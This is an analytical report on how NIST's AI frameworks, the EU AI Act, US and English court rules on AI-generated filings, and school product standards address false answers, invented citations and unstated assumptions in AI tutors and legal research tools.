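Most chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes, but there is little evidence that such notices help much. Even after a clear video warning, 9 of the 23 German children who learned Scratch with Gemini trusted its answers completely, though this doesn't show how many would have done so without the warning. Expressing uncertainty in every reply had mixed effects on learning in the follow-up study of the statistics chatbot. Training doesn't always prevent errors either, since the lawyer in *Leiske* had helped to run his firm's AI courses.

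A permanent notice that replies may be wrong doesn't help users identify which ones are, because it appears on every reply. At best it makes people more cautious in general, and it probably protects the supplier more than the user.

A warning is more informative when it appears only on doubtful answers. In Demir's test, when an item with no right holding was compared with an item that had one, the decision models gave the first a higher probability that none of the holdings applied 73% to 89% of the time. However, users may then trust answers without a warning even more, including those with consistent errors and missing conditions that uncertainty measures don't detect.

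When an answer leaves out a condition it depends on, the best warning names that condition. For example, a legal tool could add one line: "This assumes that no government agency was a party." The person appealing can check this without legal training because they know whom they sued.

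## What general AI risk frameworks require

Two general frameworks matter most for AI tutors and legal tools. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is law, although its main duties for these tools don't apply until December 2027. Under both, suppliers describe what a product is for, test it and monitor it after release. Neither framework sets a maximum rate of false answers or deals directly with unstated assumptions.

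### Govern, map, measure and manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (January 2023) lists 72 outcomes for an organisation to aim at, grouped under four functions. Govern covers the organisation, including who is responsible for an AI system and how much risk the organisation will accept. Map covers what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure means testing the system before release and during use. Manage means acting on the results, for example by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the system.

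A school district that wanted to offer an AI tutor might start by naming the person who can switch it off (govern). It would record that the pupils are 11 years old and follow a particular maths course (map). Teachers would then mark a sample of the tutor's replies (measure), and the district might stop using it for geometry if its geometry replies were poor (manage).

NIST says that the outcomes in its AI Risk Management Framework are not a checklist and that organisations may choose the ones that suit their needs and resources. A supplier can therefore truthfully claim to use the framework after adopting only part of it.

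### Confabulation in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, applies the four functions to chatbots and similar tools. It lists 12 risks, including confabulation, in which systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content". The definition also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts earlier output in the same conversation. By this definition, an AI tutor that misreads a pupil's correct working has confabulated, even if it can do the maths.

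NIST adds that a system may invent reasoning or citations to support its answer, which can make people trust the answer more. A footnote describes legal confabulations as "pervasive" in the leading models of the time. NIST lists automation bias under a separate risk but notes that it can make confabulation worse.

The Profile suggests 212 actions and labels each with the risks it addresses. Eighteen have the confabulation label: three under govern, ten under measure, five under manage and none under map. These are the most relevant to tutoring and law.

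| Action | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Sets minimum performance thresholds and uses them to decide whether to release the system |
| MS-2.5-001 | Avoids judging the system from narrow or anecdotal tests |
| MS-2.5-003 | Checks the sources and citations in its output, before and after release |
| MS-4.2-002 | Observes how it performs in real-world use |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retrains or withdraws a model that performs outside set limits |
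| MG-4.3-002 | Records reported errors, near-misses and harm |

NIST's action on citations is a single sentence. An organisation that followed it properly would find invented cases and, if its reviewers read the sources, probably also real cases cited for claims they don't support. But NIST doesn't specify how many citations to check, or whether reviewers should read each case or only confirm that it exists.

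Some of the other 12 actions are less useful here. One suggests techniques for explaining a model's output, such as working out which parts of the prompt influenced it, but these won't reveal whether a legal case is real. Map actions are absent partly because two of them, on fact-checking and on comparing output with known correct answers, are labelled "Information Integrity" instead. An appendix also warns that a good score on a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession, which is relevant to buyers of legal tools when a supplier advertises a bar exam result.

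NIST has not yet replaced either document. The page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* says a revision of the 2023 version is under way, and the main addition in 2026 is an April concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework.

In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The material on confabulation would probably stay, but NIST's description of information integrity is largely about misinformation, so the fact-checking actions listed under it could change.

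### Whose assumptions the framework covers

Organisations that follow the framework have to consider assumptions, but nearly always their own. Under Map 1.1, they document assumptions about the system's "purposes, uses, and risks". Actions in the Profile cover assumptions about the setting, data origin, model design and benchmark limits. None of the 212 actions specifically covers an unstated condition that an individual answer depends on.

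The tenant who asked about a deposit without naming a state might live in New York. A supplier could write "our users live in California" in its records, as Map 1.1 suggests, and its tool could still tell this tenant that the landlord has 21 days to return the deposit. The tenant will never see the assumption because it is documented only in the supplier's files.

A few passages come closer. Action MP-4.1-008 suggests warning systems that detect when people use a tool in a new domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold. A supplier could build a warning for questions from outside California, but it would work only if the tool had some indication of where the user lived. The outcome in Measure 2.6 is that a system can "fail safely" when it goes beyond the limits of its knowledge. Failing safely could include asking for the missing fact, but in the deposit example the tool may know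 the deadline in every state, so the question may not go beyond its legal knowledge.

NIST's definition of high-integrity information comes closest to addressing unstated assumptions. Under this definition, such information distinguishes fact from inference, acknowledges uncertainty and gives people a reasonable idea of when it might stop being valid. The answer "Your landlord has 21 days" does not meet the definition if the tool has only guessed which state the tenant lives in. However, none of NIST's suggested actions involves testing individual answers against the definition.

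The Profile suggests looking for bias by giving the system prompts with very little context, such as the single word "leader", and seeing what it fills in. Wang and Suresh did something similar when they gave chatbots short prompts about public rules without naming a country. A supplier could use the same method to find out which state's law its tool applies by default, but NIST suggests it only for finding harmful bias and offensive content.

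### Tutors and legal tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers suppliers that put AI systems on the EU market even if they are based elsewhere, so an American company selling an AI tutor in Ireland has to comply (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Apart from a few outright bans, the strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system may be high-risk, including education and the administration of justice.

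In education, the list covers systems that decide who is admitted, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes using the results to steer a student's learning at a school or college. That could describe many AI tutors, because they have to judge a student's answer before choosing what to do next.

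The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a system that decides school admissions is high-risk, but a language-learning app that doesn't lead to accreditation is not. The guidelines were still a draft in July, when Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* described them.

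A tutor that gives a pupil hints at home is, like the language app, probably not high-risk. One that a school uses to score work and assign each pupil to a level probably is high-risk. The classification is less clear for a tutor that a school provides for homework and that moves pupils to the next exercise when they get one right.

Suppliers may be able to argue that their system isn't high-risk, because the Act exempts Annex III systems that do only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the conditions are strict and that systems that profile people can't use the exemption. An AI tutor that records each pupil's weaknesses and uses them to predict what the pupil can manage would probably be profiling. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points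 out that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so having a teacher approve every mark wouldn't help.

The justice category depends on who uses the tool. It covers AI meant to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Lawyers act for clients, not the court, so a research assistant sold to law firms seems to fall outside the category, even if it runs the same software as a judge's tool.

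This distinction is reasonable for lawyers, since a false statement in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief. It is harder to defend for a self-represented litigant who asks a chatbot about a deadline, because that use also appears to be outside the category and nobody will check the answer before the deadline passes.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that many general-purpose AI providers advertise their products for uses related to Annex III categories, and gives legal research as an example. Under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to avoid the high-risk classification. Legal research for law firms still doesn't match the wording of Annex III, so this warning matters mainly for suppliers that also advertise to courts.

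The draft guidelines may not help much with this boundary. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the guidelines examine five of the eight areas in detail, and justice is not one of them. A court that bought an ordinary lawyers' tool and used it to research its rulings could also take on the supplier's duties, because Article 25 transfers them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

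### What the accuracy and oversight articles demand

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The supplier's instructions for use must state the accuracy level and the measure used. The article gives no required number, and the reported accuracy can depend greatly on the measure chosen. A supplier whose tool invented 6.57% of its citations, as GPT-5.1 did, could advertise 93% accuracy, although the share of documents without an invented citation might be far lower.

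Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing unstated assumptions. If the supplier of a judge's research tool knew that it did badly on questions that omit the date of the events, it would have to say so in the instructions. But an answer that depended on the date could still omit the warning. The supplier's technical documentation must also cover the assumptions behind its main design choices, including assumptions about the people the system is for. As with NIST, this requirement doesn't extend to the assumptions in an answer.

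Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system when necessary. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the right training and authority, which in a school would normally mean a teacher. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to read every reply, so false ones could still reach pupils.

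None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in education and justice. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

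Systems on the market before the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though special rules apply to public authorities. The effect of this exemption will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it did, few products would stay exempt for long, because suppliers replace their models often.

The Omnibus also amended the Act's original requirement that organisations that supply or use AI take measures to ensure their staff understand it well enough. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes the amended duty as less demanding. The duty applies to schools and law firms whether or not their tools are high-risk. Since August 2026, suppliers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

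### The frameworks applied to two products

Suppose one company makes a maths homework tutor for pupils aged 11 to 14, another makes a research assistant for lawyers who handle civil appeals, and both decide to follow NIST's framework. They might produce the following documents and tests (the limits are made up, because NIST supplies none).

| Function | Homework tutor | Legal research assistant |
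|---|---|---|
| Govern | A release rule: at most 2% of replies may contain false maths, and the tutor may approve at most 2% of wrong answers | A release rule: at most 0.5% of citations may be invented, and at most 3% may fail to support the claim |
| Map | A description of the pupils, the course and the methods it teaches, noting that the tutor can't know what happened in class | A list of the courts covered and the date of the latest update, noting that users are expected to read the sources |
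| Measure | Teachers mark replies to real pupils' answers, both right and wrong | Lawyers open each cited case and check that it exists, supports the claim and is still good law |
| Manage | A log of errors, with a random sample of replies for teachers to read, and a rule for withdrawing the model | A log of errors that users report, and a rule for blocking citations that fail a lookup |

The release rules determine how large the tests must be. If the tutor's true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in 150 randomly chosen replies would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Finding none is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 2%. To test the limit on approving wrong answers, the company needs 150 replies to wrong answers, so if two-thirds of the pupils in the test set were right, it would need 450 answers in all. The legal company's limit of 0.5% would require about 600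 citations with none invented.

Both companies could pass these tests and still have a serious problem with unstated assumptions. In the Veterans Affairs example, "You have 30 days" would pass the citation test if the checker saw only a question that didn't name the opponent. To find the error, the legal company could write questions in pairs, one complete and one with an important fact missing. The tool should answer the first and, for the second, either ask for the missing fact or state its assumption.

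The tutor company could test its tutor's feedback in the same way, by showing the tutor a correct solution that uses a method the course doesn't teach. The company could then check whether the tutor rejects the method or wrongly assumes that the pupil has been taught it. NIST's advice to observe real use might lead a company to think of such tests, but a company could follow the advice without thinking of them.

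Under the EU Act, the paperwork depends mainly on how each company sells its product.

| Product | Probably high-risk? | What the supplier must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives hints at home | No | A notice that the pupil is dealing with AI |
| Tutor that scores work and assigns levels for a school | Yes | A risk assessment, technical documentation with signed test reports, declared accuracy, automatic logs, and instructions for the teachers who oversee it |
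| Research assistant for law firms | No | A notice, unless it is obvious that the tool is AI |
| Research assistant for judges | Yes | The same kinds of documents as for the scoring tutor, with instructions for judges or court staff |

The school would have to follow the instructions, appoint people to oversee the scoring tutor and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using the system, a state school would also have to assess how it might affect people's fundamental rights.

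The second and fourth products could use the same models as the first and third and make the same mistakes. The difference in paperwork makes sense if the main danger is an unfair decision by an institution, such as a wrong score that puts a pupil in a lower class, but less so if it is a false explanation that the pupil believes, which can do as much harm at home as at school.

### Whether frameworks should set an error limit

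The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, doesn't set an error limit either. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, risk assessments, checks and reviews an organisation maintains. Independent auditors can certify organisations against it. Some of its controls are relevant to false answers, such as those on testing systems, informing users and reporting incidents. But a certificate shows only that a supplier has a process for dealing with errors, not how often its tutor or research assistant makes them.

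There are good reasons not to set a single error limit in a general framework. An error rate of 1% might be fine for a tool that suggests search terms but far too high for one that calculates filing deadlines. A strict limit on false answers alone would also reward tools that refuse difficult questions, and a limit based on today's benchmarks might be out of date within a year. NIST is continuing this approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

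The drawback of this flexibility is that suppliers set their own limits. In the 2024 test of legal research tools, Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of difficult queries. A company with a limit of 35% could have released a tool with that result, while a company with a limit of 10% could not, and both would have followed NIST's advice to set a limit. NIST's action doesn't require suppliers to publish their limits, so a law firm or school comparing two products might learn only that both suppliers "use the NIST framework". Suppliers also have a commercial reason to choose a limit that their product already meets.

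A framework could address much of this criticism without setting a universal limit. It could require suppliers to publish their own limit, how they count errors, and a description of the test questions, including how many lacked a necessary fact. Buyers could then judge whether the limit was strict enough for their purpose. The EU's rule on declaring accuracy is a step towards this, but it doesn't cover the homework tutor or the lawyers' assistant in the example above.

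A fixed limit seems practical for a few kinds of error. Invented citations have no use in a legal memo, and a database lookup can catch nearly all of them, so suppliers could meet a limit close to zero at little cost. Setting a limit for unstated assumptions would be much harder, because evaluators would first have to agree on which conditions an answer needs to mention.

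## Duties of lawyers, courts and suppliers to schools

Under the general frameworks, organisations should manage the risk of errors. Courts instead hold a particular person responsible for each document, as they did long before chatbots existed. Schools rely mostly on guidance for suppliers, and hardly anyone can enforce it.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most documents that people file in US federal trial courts. A lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs one certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that evidence supports the factual claims or is likely to. The signer also certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

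The rule doesn't mention AI, but judges have readily applied it to work done with AI. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, three lawyers put their names to motions that cited eight nonexistent cases. Two of them said they shouldn't be held responsible because they hadn't drafted the motions. LawNext's *Federal judge sanctions Morgan Morgan attorneys for AI generated fake cases* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument because the duty to read a document and look into the law is "nondelegable".

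In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas applied the same principle to five lawyers in a patent dispute. One had used AI to research and draft a brief without checking the results. The local lawyer received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but trusted that his colleagues had checked the citations. The lead lawyer never looked at them. The judge found that all five had violated Rule 11 by signing, excused one from further sanctions and penalised the others according to their roles.

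The Kansas decision also shows that the rule covers more than invented cases. The brief cited one invented case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, but most of the authorities the judge criticised were real. For example, the brief cited a patent case, *AVM Technologies v. Intel*, to argue that flaws in an expert's report are a matter for cross-examination, but the court in that case had excluded both of the experts it considered. The judge also listed an error where the brief stated the law correctly but attributed a quotation to the wrong case.

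Other courts have treated misdescribed cases as a separate problem from fake ones. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, in *Kruglyak v. Home Depot USA, Inc.* (2025), told a plaintiff to explain both. In the Laredo case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2025) noted wrong dates, wrong page numbers and confusion between federal and state courts, but called the misstated holdings more important.

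### Why some scholars want to change Rule 11

Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that these errors keep happening despite Rule 11 because the penalties are too small and too inconsistent to deter lawyers who save time and money by not checking. In the Rule 11 cases he collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. He also cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms said they used generative AI at work.

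Rule 11's procedure is also awkward. A party seeking sanctions must send the other side the motion and wait 21 days, and the motion can't go ahead if the other side withdraws the challenged document in that time. This "safe harbor" doesn't apply when the court acts on its own, but some judges then require bad faith, as Castel did in *Mata*. Rodriguez describes the work of another law professor, Jessica Gunder, who doubts for reasons like these that Rule 11 is adequate for dealing with AI errors.

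Rodriguez would remove the safe harbor for hallucinations, drop the bad-faith requirement, spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves, and give judges more freedom to compensate the other side. The compensation proposal seems the easiest to defend, since the opponent usually does the work of finding the errors. Removing the safe harbor is more doubtful. It would stop people from filing carelessly and withdrawing the document only when caught, but it would also remove a reason to withdraw a bad brief quickly.

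### Competence, candour and supervision

Lawyers also have professional duties outside the courtroom. The American Bar Association (ABA) explained how these apply to AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and interprets the ABA's model rules, which bind lawyers only in the form their state has adopted.

The ABA says the duty of competence doesn't require lawyers to become experts in AI, but they must understand what the particular tool can and can't do. They must also check its output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The duty of candour to the court requires them to correct false statements of law or fact, misleading arguments and omissions of controlling authority before filing. Managers should set a clear policy on AI, and supervisors should make sure that staff are trained and follow the policy.

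The flexible standard for checking is sensible, since brainstorming needs less checking than a brief does, but it is easy to abuse. The ABA suggests that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to review every contract in a larger set by hand. But a tool that makes mistakes in 14% of contracts would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through a sample of 20 without any (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A small test can therefore reveal a very bad tool, but it can't show that a tool is reliable enough to use without reviewing its work.

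### New rules on human verification

The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming, is the first federal appeals court to adopt its own rule on AI. It approved the rule on 20 November 2026, effective 1 January 2027. The rule will require lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

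*Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, gives the fullest account of a US court's rules on using AI in court documents. The filer must confirm that the authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. Factual claims need support in the case record, so the rule should also cover invented witnesses like those in the New Mexico murder appeal.

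As a penalty, the court can treat an argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines, start disciplinary proceedings and order payment of the other side's costs. РАПСИ reports that the court may penalise the lawyer, the client or both, so a client could lose an appeal because of a citation that only the lawyer had seen.

In 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule, which is quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*. It would have required filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that someone had reviewed the generated text. Many lawyers objected, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers to check their filings and added, "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable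 offense." The court later sanctioned the lawyer in *Fletcher* without a special rule.

That notice seems to contain a citation error. It refers to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), but Rule 6 concerns bankruptcy appeals. The court probably meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which covers conduct unbecoming a member of the bar.

State courts have been more willing to act. *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026) dates the rule's amendment to 28 May 2026. Filers in Florida verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the wording quoted by UNC Law Library. Connecticut followed in June. Filers there must independently verify AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence or risk losing their case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. New York's court administrators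 have also asked for comments on a proposed AI rule, according to AABANY's *Request for Public Comment from NY Courts on Proposed Rule Changes*.

Federal trial courts in Texas have taken different approaches to AI. Yeary (2026) explains that a brief in the Northern District must disclose the use of generative AI on its first page, and that the judge may ask which parts AI helped to write. The Eastern District proposed to amend its existing AI rule from December 2025, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Rule 11 still applies there.

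Some judges have written their own orders on AI. *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, from a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires a certificate with every filing, even if nobody used AI, and everyone who helped draft the document has to sign it. *Use of Generative AI*, a notice from a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, requires no separate certificate. The judge explains that Rule 11 already obliges filers to verify their sources.

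### Guidance for lawyers and judges in England

English courts have mostly relied on existing professional duties. In *Ayinde*, Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. She also thought guidance alone was not enough and called on the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical measures. The court's powers range from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator or, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings.

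The guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. It doesn't require lawyers to disclose every use of AI, though a judge may ask a lawyer to confirm they have checked its output. If a self-represented litigant seems to have used a chatbot, the judge can ask what checks they made and tell them they are responsible for what they submit. This approach is gentler than the Tenth Circuit's, but the judge applies it after the document has reached the court.

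It also warns judges that chatbots often rely heavily on American law, even in answers presented as English law. It lists American spelling and unfamiliar overseas cases as possible signs of AI use. This is one of the few official documents to directly address a tool's assumption about jurisdiction.

Rule 11 doesn't apply to US judges. Parties normally challenge a judge's mistakes by asking the judge to reconsider or by appealing. In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the federal judiciary told judges and their staff to verify AI output and not to delegate decisions to AI.

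### Whether certificates make people check

Supporters of certification don't claim that it creates a new duty. Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but the court kept seeing cases where they hadn't, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). Judges with standing orders told Law360 that the orders teach lawyers and self-represented litigants about the risks. Rodriguez also describes law professor Raymond Brescia's argument that courts should combine penalties with rules that apply before filing, because penalties come too late to prevent some of the worst harm.

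Critics think the repetition does harm. In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, the retired judge Paul Grimm says that existing rules and penalties are sufficient. Maura Grossman, a law professor, objects to the inconsistency between judges, some of whom only warned about AI while others banned it or told lawyers to keep every prompt. A lawyer who practises in several courts has to keep track of these different requirements. Daniel Linna, another academic, worries that special rules will discourage people from using good tools, including those that legal aid organisations have vetted.

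The Institute for Justice's *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) makes the most detailed case against the Fifth Circuit's proposal. It compares a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to write an entire motion with one who writes the motion and asks ChatGPT to make a section clearer. Both would have to disclose that they had used AI, so the second lawyer might avoid a useful tool or lie about using it. A lawyer might also copy a sentence from a colleague's research memo without knowing that AI wrote it.

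These are good objections to disclosing AI use, but weaker objections to certifying that someone has checked the citations. A lawyer who doesn't know where a sentence came from can still read the case it cites. The Institute for Justice concedes this by suggesting, as a fallback, a narrower statement that filers have confirmed the accuracy of any AI-generated text. The Tenth Circuit's rule is closer to this narrower statement, although a certificate that applies only to AI-assisted filings still reveals that the filer used AI.

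The remaining disagreement is whether signing another statement would change what lawyers do. *Mata* suggests that it depends on the lawyer. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, and having to certify that he had found and read each case might have stopped him. LoDuca swore to the April filing without asking questions and would probably have signed a certificate too.

If that is right, certificates should help most with people, many of them self-represented, who don't know that chatbots invent cases. But these people are the least likely to read a court's local rules before filing and the least able to do what the Tenth Circuit asks. A litigant might misread a case in good faith, sign the certificate and lose the appeal.

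Courts could reduce this burden by stating the requirement in plain language on the filing form, with a link to a free case database. They could also give self-represented litigants a chance to correct a first mistake. The penalties in the Tenth Circuit's rule are optional, so its judges could allow this.

Nobody seems to have measured whether certificates work. Comparing courts that have them with courts that don't would be misleading, because courts tend to adopt such rules after they have had trouble. Researchers could instead check random samples of briefs from before and after January 2027, when the Tenth Circuit's rule starts, both there and in circuits without a rule, to see whether false citations fell faster in the Tenth.

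### Misdescribed cases and law from the wrong place

The rules differ in which errors they cover. Suppose a tenant in Florida sues a landlord over a deposit and, following a chatbot's advice, cites California's 21-day rule. The filing appears to satisfy the wording of Florida's new rule, because the statute exists, the citation is accurate, and the wording does not require that the cited law apply in Florida.

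| Rule or guidance | Invented case | Real case misdescribed | Real law from the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Covered | Covered | Covered if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the mistake |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Covered | Covered | Covered, since lawyers must include controlling authority |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Covered | Covered | Unclear, since a case can support an argument without being binding |
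| Florida rule | Covered | Depends on how courts read "accurately cited" | Probably not covered |
| Colorado judge's order | Covered | Covered if AI wrote the description | Covered only if "accuracy" includes whether the law applies |
| Northern District of Texas rule | Disclosure of AI use only | Disclosure of AI use only | Disclosure of AI use only |

The older, general duties therefore cover more than some of the new ones. A rule that lists particular checks is easier to follow, but people may treat the list as complete. Courts could add to the list a statement that the cited law applies in this court and was in force on the relevant date. That would make filers think about jurisdiction, though only those who knew some law could make that statement reliably.

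Court rules don't help people who never file anything. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs that they have 30 days to appeal, and they give up on day 35, nobody signs a certificate and no judge learns of the mistake. A lawyer who gave the same advice could face a complaint or a negligence claim, but the chatbot's supplier doesn't owe the user the same professional duty.

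General consumer law places some limits on what suppliers can claim. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The same law would apply to a company that invented an accuracy figure for an AI tutor, but it doesn't require companies to publish one.

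### Product standards for schools

The most specific official standards for AI products in schools are probably those of England's Department for Education. The department published them in January 2025 as *Generative AI: product safety expectations*, then revised them in January 2026 and renamed them "standards". They are written for suppliers as well as schools, and cover filtering of harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance.

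Under the standards, suppliers should test a product with a realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions before release. They should also assess risks and have a formal complaints process. But the standards set no maximum rate of false answers, and suppliers don't have to report how often an AI tutor approves wrong work. A tutor could therefore block harmful images and protect pupils' data but still teach pupils incorrect answers.

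The 2026 revision added sections on pupils' cognitive and emotional development, mental health and manipulation. Under the first, a product should encourage pupils to think for themselves and avoid giving complete answers by default. The Turkish experiment supports this well, since ready-made answers probably did more harm there than wrong ones. The section on manipulation is somewhat relevant to sycophancy, but a tutor that politely accepts a misconception isn't necessarily manipulating anyone.

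These standards are not law, but England's statutory safeguarding guidance refers schools to them, and schools must have regard to that guidance. A school that ignored the standards might have to explain why to inspectors, but the supplier would face no direct penalty.

American guidance is looser. In July 2025 the US Department of Education told schools they could spend federal grants on AI, including AI tutoring, if they followed the ordinary grant rules. It set out principles, including that educators should lead and that parents should be able to understand how the systems work, but it set no accuracy test. In a 2024 guide, the federal government had asked developers for evidence that their products work, but this was also voluntary.

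Most states have published guidance, which usually tells teachers and pupils to check AI output. Washington's, for instance, recommends that people start with their own question and finish by reviewing the AI's answer themselves. This is better advice for teachers than for pupils, who often can't tell which answers are wrong. Ohio has gone further and required school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but a district can comply without testing any product.

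UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, addressed its 2023 *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* mainly to governments. It recommends a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with chatbots. It also recommends that institutions check that a tool suits their teaching before they adopt it, and that providers be open about their products' limitations. These recommendations are not binding unless a ministry writes them into law.

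Parents and schools can also consult independent reviews. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tries products itself and publishes a risk level for each. In August 2025 it rated AI assistants for teachers, including those from Khan Academy and Google, as a moderate risk overall. Reviews like this can reveal problems that a supplier wouldn't advertise. But one rating covers bias, privacy and harmful content as well as accuracy, so a school can't use it to work out how often a tutor misjudges a pupil's working. The rating also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

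| Source | What it asks about accuracy | Testing | Disclosure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education, England | No error limit | By the supplier, before release and for new versions | Safety policies and a complaints process | No, though safeguarding guidance refers to it |
| US Department of Education, 2025 | No error limit | No set test | Openness with parents | No, apart from the ordinary grant rules |
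| UNESCO | Institutions should check that a tool is suitable | Before adoption | Providers should explain limitations | No |
| Common Sense Media | Part of a wider risk rating | By its own reviewers | Publishes its findings | No |

None of these tells a supplier to test what its tutor does when the pupil leaves something out.

### Who answers for the error

When a false citation reaches a court, the judge holds whoever signed the filing responsible. In the Kansas case, the division of work affected the penalties but not who had broken the rule. This is harsh on someone who trusted a colleague, but it makes clear to a firm who was responsible.

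By comparison, four parties are involved when an AI tutor accepts 7 × 8 = 54. One company trained the model, another wrote the tutor's instructions, the school bought the product and a teacher assigned the exercise. Each has an excuse that is partly true. The company that trained the model can say that it never designed the model for ten-year-olds. The tutoring company can blame the model, the school can point to the supplier's assurances, and the teacher could not realistically read every reply.

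The Department for Education accepts that some of its standards depend on companies further up the supply chain, but says that whoever deals directly with schools is responsible for assuring that the product meets them. This is sensible because the tutoring company can test the whole product and change models if one performs badly. The school can also write the duty into its contract, which would make the duty enforceable even though the standards aren't.

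The legal arrangement puts almost all the responsibility on the user, which is a gap of its own. If a company sells a research tool that misreads cases, the court will fine the lawyer who relied on it. This is defensible for professionals, who charge for their judgment and can read the sources. It is much less fair to self-represented litigants, who sign the same certificate but have neither the training nor a colleague to ask.

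Schools could adopt the idea of a named responsible person without the fines. The supplier might name someone to sign a short statement for each version of the tutor, giving the date of the last test, the share of wrong answers the tutor approved and the share of correct answers it rejected. The school might name someone who can switch the tutor off. Naming these people would work as Rule 11 does only if somebody also looked for errors, because a classroom has no opposing lawyer to find them. The person at the school would need time to read a random sample of conversations, and the contract would have to give them access.
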